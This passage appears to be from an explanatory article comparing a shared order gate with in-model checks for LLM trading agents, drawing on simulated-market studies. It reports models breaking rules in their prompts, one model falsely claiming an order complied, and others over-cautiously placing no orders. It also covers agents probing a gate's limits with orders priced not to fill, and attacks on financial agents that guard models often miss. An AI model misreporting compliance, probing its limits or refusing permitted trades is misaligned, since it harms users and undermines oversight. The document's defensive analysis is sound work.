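Wang and Saxena tested three controls with 400 agents. The first, a halt, freezes new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall within one minute. It depends only on prices, so it never waits for a model. The second, a set of hard limits outside the model, caps each position at 300 shares and stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3%. The third, corroboration, lets an agent act on a headline only if a second source confirms it.

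They also tried two shocks without false news: a large sale that a market without agents could absorb, and a crash like the one in May 2010, when US share prices plunged and recovered within the hour. The table gives the average deepest fall with DeepSeek agents.

| Controls | False headline | Large sale | 2010-style crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| 400 agents, no controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
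| Halt only | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Hard limits only | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Corroboration only | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Halt and hard limits | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| All three | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |

The halt provided most of the protection after the headline. Hard limits alone reduced the average fall but still left a crash in 6% of runs. The agents sold on the headline before any of them had lost 3%, so the loss limit triggered too late to stop the first sales. The 300-share cap couldn't stop these sales either, because it blocks only purchases.

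Corroboration eliminated the agents' reaction to the headline but had no effect on the other two shocks, in which the agents reacted to prices. It also depends on the second source being independent. When a second outlet copied the false report and half of the 400 agents accepted it as confirmation, 88% of runs crashed again.

When Wang and Saxena replaced the 3% loss limit, which stopped trades, with a stop-loss that sold the position, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The first forced sales pushed other agents past their own thresholds, which triggered more sales. A stop-loss that makes sense for one account can crash the price if hundreds of accounts share the same setting.

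This supports having a user's gate briefly halt the agent's orders after a sudden price fall, which requires only a price feed. One user's halt won't prevent a crash that hundreds of other agents are causing, but it can keep that user's agent from selling near the bottom. In the runs with 400 agents and no controls, the agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at prices at least 5% below what the shares were worth.

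A halt is risky because the price may never recover. Wang and Saxena tested a case in which the company really had lost 8% of its value, and investors still did better with the halt and hard limits than without them. But in their market, other traders always bring the price back to the company's true value. In a real market, the shares could keep falling during the ten-minute halt and afterwards. The user should therefore be able to sell during the halt, either through the gate's emergency mode or by contacting the broker.

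False halts are the other drawback. In an hour with no shock, the halt stopped trading an average of 0.6 times in a market of 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times in a market of 400 Gemini agents. Requiring a sharper fall to trigger the halt cut those averages to 0.2 and 1.5. With both the halt and the hard limits in place, the Gemini agents' trading in a calm hour dropped from 9.8% of their holdings to 4.1%. A tight cap again caused much of the drop. The agents already held 300 shares, so a 300-share cap blocked every purchase, and with a 600-share cap they traded as much as before.

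A user can't count on the exchange to intervene either. US exchanges pause trading in a stock when its price moves too far from its recent average. Wang and Saxena added this rule to their market, but it didn't trigger after the false headline in any of 300 runs. The agents' sales took place over four minutes, so the average fell along with the price.

### What the published code leaves out

People who build trading agents often start from published research code. Wang and Saxena examined 15 academic designs, and none of the seven with an official code release enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model.

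In TradingAgents, which has more than 100,000 stars on GitHub, the stop-loss is a field in the report that the model fills in. FinAgent includes a strategy with a stop-loss, but the main program never runs that strategy. QuantAgent's paper describes a risk agent and a stop-loss, but the released code contains neither.

These gaps have not necessarily cost anyone money, because the seven releases only produce trading decisions or test strategies on past data, and none can send an order. But someone could lose money by connecting one to a brokerage account and assuming that the code includes the risk controls described in its paper. A later survey of 26 options agents by the same researchers found similar gaps in systems that can trade.

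In the code audit, a Claude model did much of the labelling. It ran three times for each release, and the runs disagreed on about 11% of the ratings. The finding about missing limits is more reliable because separate software also searched the code for those limits.

### What a gate can't judge

A gate can check whether the account can afford an order and whether the order fits the user's limits, but not whether the news behind the order is true or the trade is a good one. Suppose the agent from the carmaker example reads a false report of a recall and proposes selling 50 of the account's 100 shares at $40. The $2,000 order lowers exposure and passes every limit in that envelope.

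A news check in the gate would help only with the crudest fakes. The four real hoaxes that Wang and Saxena replayed originally came from a hacked news account, a press-release service and social media accounts with verification badges. A check of the source's name alone would probably have passed them all. A gate that evaluated the content would need a language model, which an attacker could mislead too.

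The gate can reduce the damage without verifying what is true. For example, it could require the user's approval before the agent sells more than a quarter of a holding within an hour. This would interrupt some sensible sales but give the user a chance to check the news.

A model can lose money through bad judgment even when no false headline misleads it. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment, Prediction Arena, in which six leading language models each traded with $10,000 on the prediction market Kalshi for 57 days. Fixed code limited each model to 15% of its money in any one market. The cap held throughout, but all six models still lost between 16% and 31% of their money. A 15% cap prevents one bad bet from emptying the account, but seven bets are enough to commit all of it. Halting new bets after a 10% drawdown would probably have stopped the betting earlier.

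Even when a proposal passes every automatic check, a lot can depend on a person's judgment. Zhang and Li's agent trades in a simulated account at live market prices and reviews its own strategies each night. Code checks each proposed change for consistency, including whether it would give the agent more authority. For the first two and a half weeks, the operator also had to approve each change. The operator approved four changes and rejected two because of a disagreement about the market, although both had passed the automatic checks.

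For the next five weeks, changes took effect without approval once they passed the code checks. The checks rejected none of the 56 changes the agent made. The operator later removed 11 of the 19 trading rules the agent had added by itself, typically after eight days. With one operator and no real money, the experiment doesn't show whether those 11 rules would have lost money. But on a real account, the agent could have traded on them for more than a week before the operator removed them.

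Zhang and Li's system also has a mode between full autonomy and a complete stop. If the account's drawdown passes a set threshold, the agent can keep proposing changes, but the operator must approve each one until the operator resets the system. A gate could require the user's approval for trades in the same way. The user would then be reviewing trades when the agent's own judgment is most doubtful.

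## Is one shared gate better than a check inside each model?

A check inside the model can take into account the reason for a trade, which a shared gate can't do. It can also lead the model to plan trades that fit the user's limits, whereas a gate only rejects trades that don't. But an in-model check covers only one model and may fail when that model does.

Developers build in-model checks in four main ways. They write the limits into the prompt, have another language model review each trade, train the trading model to stay within the limits, or filter its actions.

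### Limits in the prompt

The simplest in-model check is an instruction such as "Never hold more than $10,000 of one stock." It takes a minute to write, and the model can plan around it from the start. *FINRS* (2025) builds risk into the model's reasoning steps and position sizing. With either approach, the limit holds only if the model applies it correctly every time.

*ReguSim* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models break rules that are in their prompt. Each model began with $100,000 in a simulated market and made three decisions a day for ten days. The rules varied between sessions and included bans on short selling and on trading after large daily price moves. Fixed code accepted or rejected every order, so the rejections show what the models would have done without a gate.

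| Model | Orders rejected | Sessions without any orders | Decisions that led to a trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.9% | 42.5% | 15.6% |
| Claude Fable | 11.5% | 10.7% | 38.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 18.9% | 17.2% | 26.2% |

Astra's rejection record looks best partly because a session without orders counts as a session without rejections. Without those sessions, the average rejection rate is about 15.5% for Astra, 12.9% for Claude and 22.8% for Kimi.

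Other instructions in the prompt can conflict with the limits. In some sessions, the model was told to be aggressive or to "push every boundary". With an aggressive persona, 14.6% of Astra's orders failed, compared with 3.2% with a conservative one. These sessions used different price paths, so the persona may not explain the whole gap.

The prompts also left out some facts that the code used, such as how many shares the model had bought that day. With these facts added, the rejection rates were 7.8% for Astra and 12.3% for Claude, so missing data probably don't explain most of the failures. Too few sessions could be matched for a firm comparison.

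A model can also state a rule correctly and then break it. In an earlier run, DeepSeek V4 Pro noted that a share price had risen 15.4%, well beyond the market's 10% daily band. It then tried to sell 900 shares at that price and claimed that the order complied with every rule.

Wang and colleagues report that the six models in Prediction Arena frequently ignored the risk guidance in their prompts, even though they were trading real money, while the 15% cap in fixed code held. RISCTrade, a 2026 benchmark that Nandi and colleagues cite, also tests whether models follow a risk mandate as they trade.

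### A language model as risk manager

A second language model can review each trade before execution. It can apply rules that are hard to code, such as "avoid trades based on rumours", and unlike the trading model, it isn't tasked with making a profit.

Luo and colleagues tested four models in this role. Each reviewed 256 recorded orders, half of which the code had rejected. The table shows how many of the rejected orders each model wrongly accepted.

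| Reviewer | Given the rules, account and order | Also given the trader's explanation | Also told to check each number |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.9% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 17.5% | 18.3% | 15.7% |
| Claude Fable | 6.2% | 14.8% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K3 | 20.3% | 17.6% | 17.0% |

The trader's explanation more than doubled the errors of Claude, the most accurate reviewer, from 8 to 19 on 128 bad orders. Telling Claude to check the explanation against the account data cut its errors to 2. The other reviewers showed no clear change. Access to the reason for a trade, which is supposed to be an advantage of checks inside each model, misled Claude here.

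False rejections were very rare. All the false acceptances involved cash, holdings or leverage, which ordinary code can check exactly. A reviewing model therefore adds little to checks of numerical limits and is more useful for questions that code can't answer.

A language model may not be the best tool for spotting market manipulation. Luo and colleagues tested four language models on this task, using 900 trading records. The best scored 70.9% on a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms. A simple statistical classifier scored 89.2%, although it had learned from 900 labelled examples and the language models had none.

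A reviewer must also withstand people who try to mislead it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested attacks on agents in 31 simulated financial tasks, including loan approvals, insurance claims and securities trading. Without extra protection, attacks succeeded 50% of the time against Qwen3-Max and 6.7% against Claude Haiku 4.5. Persuasion through role-play generally worked better than hiding instructions in code. For every model, at least one of the eight attack techniques worked on a fifth or more of the 107 planted weaknesses.

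Yang and colleagues then tested three guard models, which are language models trained to recognise dangerous text:

| Guard model | Attacks detected | Ordinary requests wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 61.1% | 29.9% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 37.4% | 43.9% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 22.1% | 12.2% |

If 10 of 1,000 requests were attacks, Llama Guard 4 would catch about 6 of them at these rates. It would also wrongly flag about 296 of the other 990 requests, and few users would leave it on with that many false alarms.

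Yang and colleagues didn't test a trading gate in *FinVault*, so their results don't show that one would have done better. Only five of the 31 tasks are about securities, and a position cap can't stop an agent from approving a fraudulent insurance claim. The agents also ran on older models than those in *ReguSim*.

### Training under constraints

A developer can train a model to stay within limits by reducing its reward whenever it breaks one. The model may then learn strategies that work well inside the limits, without the delay of an extra check. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026), a review, accepts that trained systems can learn constraints but argues that they still need hard controls on credit and price. A system with good average results can still occasionally fail to carry out a trade that reduces risk.

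Most investors can't retrain Claude or GPT to follow their limits. Retraining is also a slow way to change a limit. Someone who lowers a cap from $10,000 to $8,000 can update a gate in seconds, but a model that learned the old cap needs more training, unless its developer made the cap an input.

*FinRL-DeepSeek Risk-First Architecture Structural Constraints for LLM-Driven Trading Agents* (2026), a preprint, limits risk through both training and a rule outside the trained agent. A language model reads financial news for signs of a crash, and a filter discards its less reliable warnings. The trading agent's reward penalizes dangerous exposure, and a circuit breaker in fixed code can force the agent to sell.

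In a test on US technology shares, this design reduced the largest drawdown from 58.37% to 56.09%. An account that peaked at $10,000 would have fallen to $4,391 instead of $4,163. These two figures don't separate the effect of the penalty from that of the circuit breaker, because the design adds both at once.

### Filters on one model's actions

A filter between one model and the market is called a shield. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh et al., 2018) applies the idea to programs that learn by trial and error. The shield can either offer the program only safe actions or replace any unsafe action the program chooses.

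*Safe and Compliant Cross-Market Trade Execution via Constrained RL and Zero-Knowledge Audits* (Borjigin and He, 2025) tested a shield of the second type in a simulated market. The agent, which isn't a language model, learned by trial and error to sell 100,000 shares on two exchanges in a day. The shield limited its sales to 10% of each exchange's trading volume in each minute and reduced any order that would exceed the limit. It also raised any selling price that was too far below the market price.

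Training needed an extra step because of the shield. If the agent proposes 15% of the volume and the shield cuts this to 10%, the result is the same as if it had proposed 10%, so the agent can't learn the limit from the result. Borjigin and He therefore penalised the agent for its original proposal even though the shield had corrected it.

Over 100 simulated days, the shielded agent never broke a limit. An agent trained with the same penalties but trading without the shield broke one 1.7 times a day on average, and once took 15.3% of a minute's trading volume. The shielded agent's trading costs averaged 0.0215% of the order's value, compared with 0.0205% for the agent without the shield. The difference, $100 on a $10 million order, is too small to distinguish from chance.

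In one run, after the shield was turned off partway through a day, the agent soon sold about 20% of a minute's volume, double the limit. The training penalties had taught it something about the limit, but not enough to keep it within the limit without the shield.

This is the most direct comparison between training alone and training with a fixed check, and it favours the check. However, Borjigin and He list no violations for a strategy that tried to sell all the shares at once, so it is unclear how consistently they counted violations. They also tested only one agent under the shield, so the study can't show whether several agents should share a shield.

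A shield uses the same kind of fixed rules as a gate and can enforce a limit on one model just as reliably. The case for a shared gate therefore depends on what happens when a user has several models.

### Five models and one stock

Suppose a user wants at most $10,000 in any one stock and runs five models, each with its own check. If every check has a $10,000 cap, all five can work correctly while the models together buy $50,000 of the same stock. This could plausibly happen because models from different companies can react to the same news in the same way, as they did to Wang and Saxena's false headline.

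The user can keep five models within a $10,000 limit on a stock by capping each at $2,000. But if only one model proposes buying the stock, it has to stop at $2,000, and the other $8,000 of the limit stays unused. A shared gate can let that model buy $10,000, then reject purchases by the other four until the first model sells.

Separate checks could also enforce the user's overall limits if they shared their holdings and open orders. But they would also need a common lock to handle simultaneous proposals, which would make them effectively one shared gate split into five parts.

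A shared gate is also easier to change and audit. When the user lowers the cap to $8,000, they change one setting instead of five, and no model keeps using the old cap. The gate records every decision in one log, and tests of the gate cover all five models. If a thorough test takes ten hours, testing five different checks takes fifty, so a busy user will probably test each one less carefully.

### When a check is defective

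The strongest objection to a shared gate is that it is a single point of failure. Suppose each check independently has a 2% chance of having a defect that lets bad orders through. The chance that five separate checks are all free of such defects is 0.98⁵, or about 90.4%.

| | Five separate checks | One shared gate |
|---|---|---|
| At least one model exposed | 9.6% | 2% |
| All five models exposed | About 3 in a billion | 2% |
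| Expected number of exposed models | 0.1 | 0.1 |

If each exposed model would lose $1,000, the expected loss is $100 with either design. The better design depends on how many models' losses the account could survive. If any one model could empty the account, the shared gate is safer, because it has a 2% chance of failing, while the chance that at least one of five separate checks fails is 9.6%. If the account could survive losses from one model but not from all five, separate checks are safer.

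The defects may not be independent, however. Five checks that use the same code or price feed can fail together, and so can five prompts given to the same model. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) describes 3,505 customer-funded accounts that traded crypto for three weeks, all using the same Qwen model. If that model misread a limit, it could make the same mistake in thousands of accounts. One defect could then defeat all the separate checks, just as it could defeat a shared gate, and separate checks still couldn't cap the total.

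The 2% figure may also differ between the two designs. The user can test a shared gate more carefully, making a defect less likely. But one bad update reaches every model at once, and a shared component can do great damage within minutes, as Knight Capital's order router did. To catch a bad update, the user can run the new version alongside the old one for a few days without letting it send orders, then review every proposal on which they disagree.

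### Planning within the limits

The best argument for a check inside each model is that a model can often find a good trade within the limits if it considers them early. Suppose a model expects one carmaker to do better than another. It proposes buying $6,000 of the first and shorting $6,000 of the second, but the user's cap is $4,000 per stock. A gate would reject both orders, whereas a model with the cap in its prompt could propose $4,000 on each side, which keeps the trade balanced.

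A gate can't always repair a plan by shrinking the order. The model may have set the order's size together with an entry price, a stop order and a time to sell, and a smaller order might need different ones.

*SwingGuard* (Su, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether early information about risk helps. In its system, GPT-4o chooses a target position in bitcoin and ether once a day. A risk controller reassesses the market every five minutes, sets a cap on the position, and can sell if conditions worsen. Fixed code then keeps the position under the cap.

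In the full version, the model receives the controller's assessment and cap before it chooses a position. A second version applies the same controller only after the model has chosen. A third has no controller, though the model's own stop orders remain. Su and colleagues replayed the market from August 2024 to January 2025, with these results after trading costs:

| Version | Return | Largest drawdown | Sharpe ratio (return relative to volatility) |
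|---|---|---|---|
| Risk information before the choice, controller afterwards | 37.2% | 6.4% | 2.98 |
| Controller afterwards only | 35.0% | 8.6% | 2.79 |
| No controller | 23.0% | 14.2% | 1.87 |

Adding the controller made a much bigger difference than telling the model about risk in advance. But telling the model in advance also seems to have helped, with a slightly higher return and a smaller drawdown.

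The evidence for that second effect is weak. The test covers two closely related assets in one six-month period, and Su and colleagues give no uncertainty ranges for the differences. A few lucky trades could explain a gap of two percentage points.

The controller also does more than a gate. On 18 December 2024, for example, it sold a bitcoin position worth 30% of the account before the price fell by almost 9%. A gate that only rejects proposals would have left the position open. No version gave the model the risk information without also using the controller, so the experiment can't show whether a well-informed model would still need outside checks.

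### Dividing a shared budget

Once five models share a $10,000 cap, the user has to decide how much of it each can use. Equal shares of $2,000 are predictable but leave money idle. First come, first served uses the whole cap, but a model that trades often can crowd out one that waits for better opportunities.

A compromise is to reserve $1,000 for each model and put the other $5,000 in a common pool. One model can then hold up to $6,000, the other four can always buy $1,000 each, and the total never exceeds $10,000. The gate can enforce this with the same calculation it uses for the overall cap, as long as it records which model made each trade.

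Open orders can tie up part of the pool unnecessarily. If a model offers to buy $5,000 of the stock at 20% below the market price, the gate has to reserve the money even though the order will probably never fill. The gate could cancel unfilled orders after an hour, or limit how much of the pool one model can tie up in open orders.

In a pooled account, model B could also sell shares that model A bought, because the broker records only one holding per stock. This breaks none of the usual limits, but the shares may still be part of model A's hedge. The gate should therefore keep a separate record of each model's holdings and, by default, let each model sell only its own. The user must still be able to sell everything.

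The division needs regular review. If one model keeps receiving rejections while another hasn't used its share for a month, the user may want to move some of the budget to the first. The gate shouldn't do this automatically based on recent profits, because a model can make money for months by taking a risk that hasn't gone wrong yet.

### What to tell the models

A model can plan within the limits only if it receives them. The gate can provide them in a fixed format before each decision, for example "maximum purchase of this stock: $1,020". This is more reliable than a sentence in the prompt, which may be out of date and doesn't account for the other models' trades. The gate still has to check the proposal, because another order may reduce the amount available before the model acts.

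More information about limits doesn't always improve trading. In Nandi and colleagues' experiment, a reminder about proper conduct made Haiku trade less, although there was almost no bad behaviour to prevent. In *ReguSim*, Astra placed no orders in many sessions, which may also be a sign of excessive caution. The rules in *LiveMACE* address this by discouraging agents from staying inactive just to avoid breaking a limit. Agents can still hold cash, but only deliberately, to protect capital.

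The remaining room can also reveal what other models are doing. If the cap is $10,000 and the gate shows $1,200 left, a model can calculate that the account has $8,800 in holdings and open orders. This is harmless if all the models belong to the user, but an outside company that runs one of them could use the information in its own trading.

Hiding the number only slows such an agent down. It can propose orders of different sizes, priced so they won't fill, see which ones pass, and cancel them. Ten well-chosen attempts would narrow a range of $10,000 to about $10. Giving each outside agent a fixed share is safer, because the agent's remaining room then depends only on its own trades.

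Giving a model the reasons for a rejection helps it correct its next proposal, but it is hard to tell whether the reasons themselves matter or whether any message would make the model more careful. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) includes a test that can separate the two. After the risk check has changed a trade, some models get a true report, others get a placebo report, and others get none. If the placebo works as well as the true report, detailed reasons aren't what changes the model's behaviour.

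### Trading at the edge of a limit

Some models trade almost up to their limits. Borjigin and He's shielded agent accounted for up to 9.8% of a minute's trading volume when the limit was 10%. That may be the best way to sell a large order, but if a model always keeps a holding just under its cap, even a small price rise will push the holding over the cap without a trade (a passive breach).

If several models do this, the cap in effect sets the position's size. The user should therefore set the cap at an amount they would be content to hold for months, rather than the most they could tolerate for a day.

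Setting the purchase limit below the cap leaves room for price rises. It also helps here, because a model given only the lower limit will tend to stop buying there.

Repeated rejections suggest that a model is testing the limit or applying it incorrectly. The gate in *Execution Is the New Attack Surface* includes a cooldown, which can make an agent wait before it trades again. After five rejections in an hour, for example, a user's gate could pause a model's purchases and send the user the log. The pause shouldn't block sales that reduce risk.

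The log should also record how close each accepted order came to a limit. A model whose orders are almost always between 95% and 100% of the maximum may never have an order rejected, but it would probably trade more if the gate failed, which makes it a poor backup.

### Outages

If a shared gate fails closed, all five models have to stop adding risk at the same time. US stock exchanges are open for about 1,640 hours a year, so a gate that is unavailable 0.1% of the time would stop the models from trading for about 1.6 hours. With five equally reliable separate checks, each model would lose the same amount of time, but when one check failed, the other four models could usually continue, including any that were managing a hedge.

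A backup gate reduces the time lost to an outage, but if both gates act as the primary gate at once, they may each approve an order for the last $1,000 of the cap. The backup should take over only after the first gate has lost its ability to send orders, and it needs an up-to-date copy of the record. It also won't help if the outage was caused by a defect in software that both gates run.

Adding a check inside each model can reduce the time it is able to trade, because both its own check and the gate must be working. If each is down 0.1% of the time, the model can lose about 3.3 hours of trading a year. The gate can also slow trading down. Xia and colleagues consider independent, fixed rules necessary for real-world trading agents, and say the key engineering challenge is enforcing them without unacceptable delays.

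For an ordinary investor, a few lost hours a year are usually a reasonable tradeoff. They matter more to a market maker, or to anyone whose models must trade often to keep a hedge in place.

### Using both

In most cases the user should have a shared gate and also give each model the limits. Suppose the gate and each in-model check all have an independent 2% chance of being defective. A bad order from a given model gets through only if both of its checks are defective, a 0.04% chance. With five models, the expected number exposed falls from 0.1 with only one kind of check to 0.002 with both.

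Shared mistakes take away much of this benefit. Suppose a tenth of each check's defects come from a common cause, such as a wrong price that both checks use. The chance that both fail then rises to about 0.23%, nearly six times as high as if the checks were independent. That is still far below the 2% for a single check, but making the checks more independent would help more than adding a third check with the same price feed.

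The calculation also assumes that both checks can catch the same error. An in-model check can often catch an oversized order, but if it doesn't have the other models' trades, it can't catch a breach of the total limit, so the gate is the only check on that limit.

A prompt is also a much weaker second layer than you might think from the 2% figure. If the gate failed while Claude sent 100 orders, and Claude broke rules as often as it did in *ReguSim*, about 11 or 12 bad orders would go through. A shield in fixed code would be a better backup for the most dangerous errors, such as an extra zero in an order or an unlimited loss on options.

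The gate should fetch its own prices and do its own calculations so that the layers stay independent. It should never accept a model's output as proof that an order has passed a check. The user can enter each limit once and have the gate send it to the models, which avoids mismatched settings. A typing error would then affect both layers, so the user should confirm each limit before it takes effect.

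The gate should enforce every limit the user can express as a number, including caps on totals. The models can handle what the gate can't, such as choosing sizes for linked trades, looking for a second source before acting on news, and explaining why a trade makes sense. Their prompts can set a slightly lower cap than the gate's, say $9,500 instead of $10,000, so that small price changes don't cause rejections.

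A user with one model and one account gains less from a shared gate, because they have no total across models to control. A shield around that model, or limits at the broker, may be enough. But if the user plans to add a second model later, building the check as a separate gate from the start is easier.

Before relying on the models' own checks as a second layer, the user can test them by running the models in a simulated account where the gate records its decisions but blocks nothing. The orders the gate would have rejected show how well the models keep to the limits on their own. The user should repeat the test after each model update.
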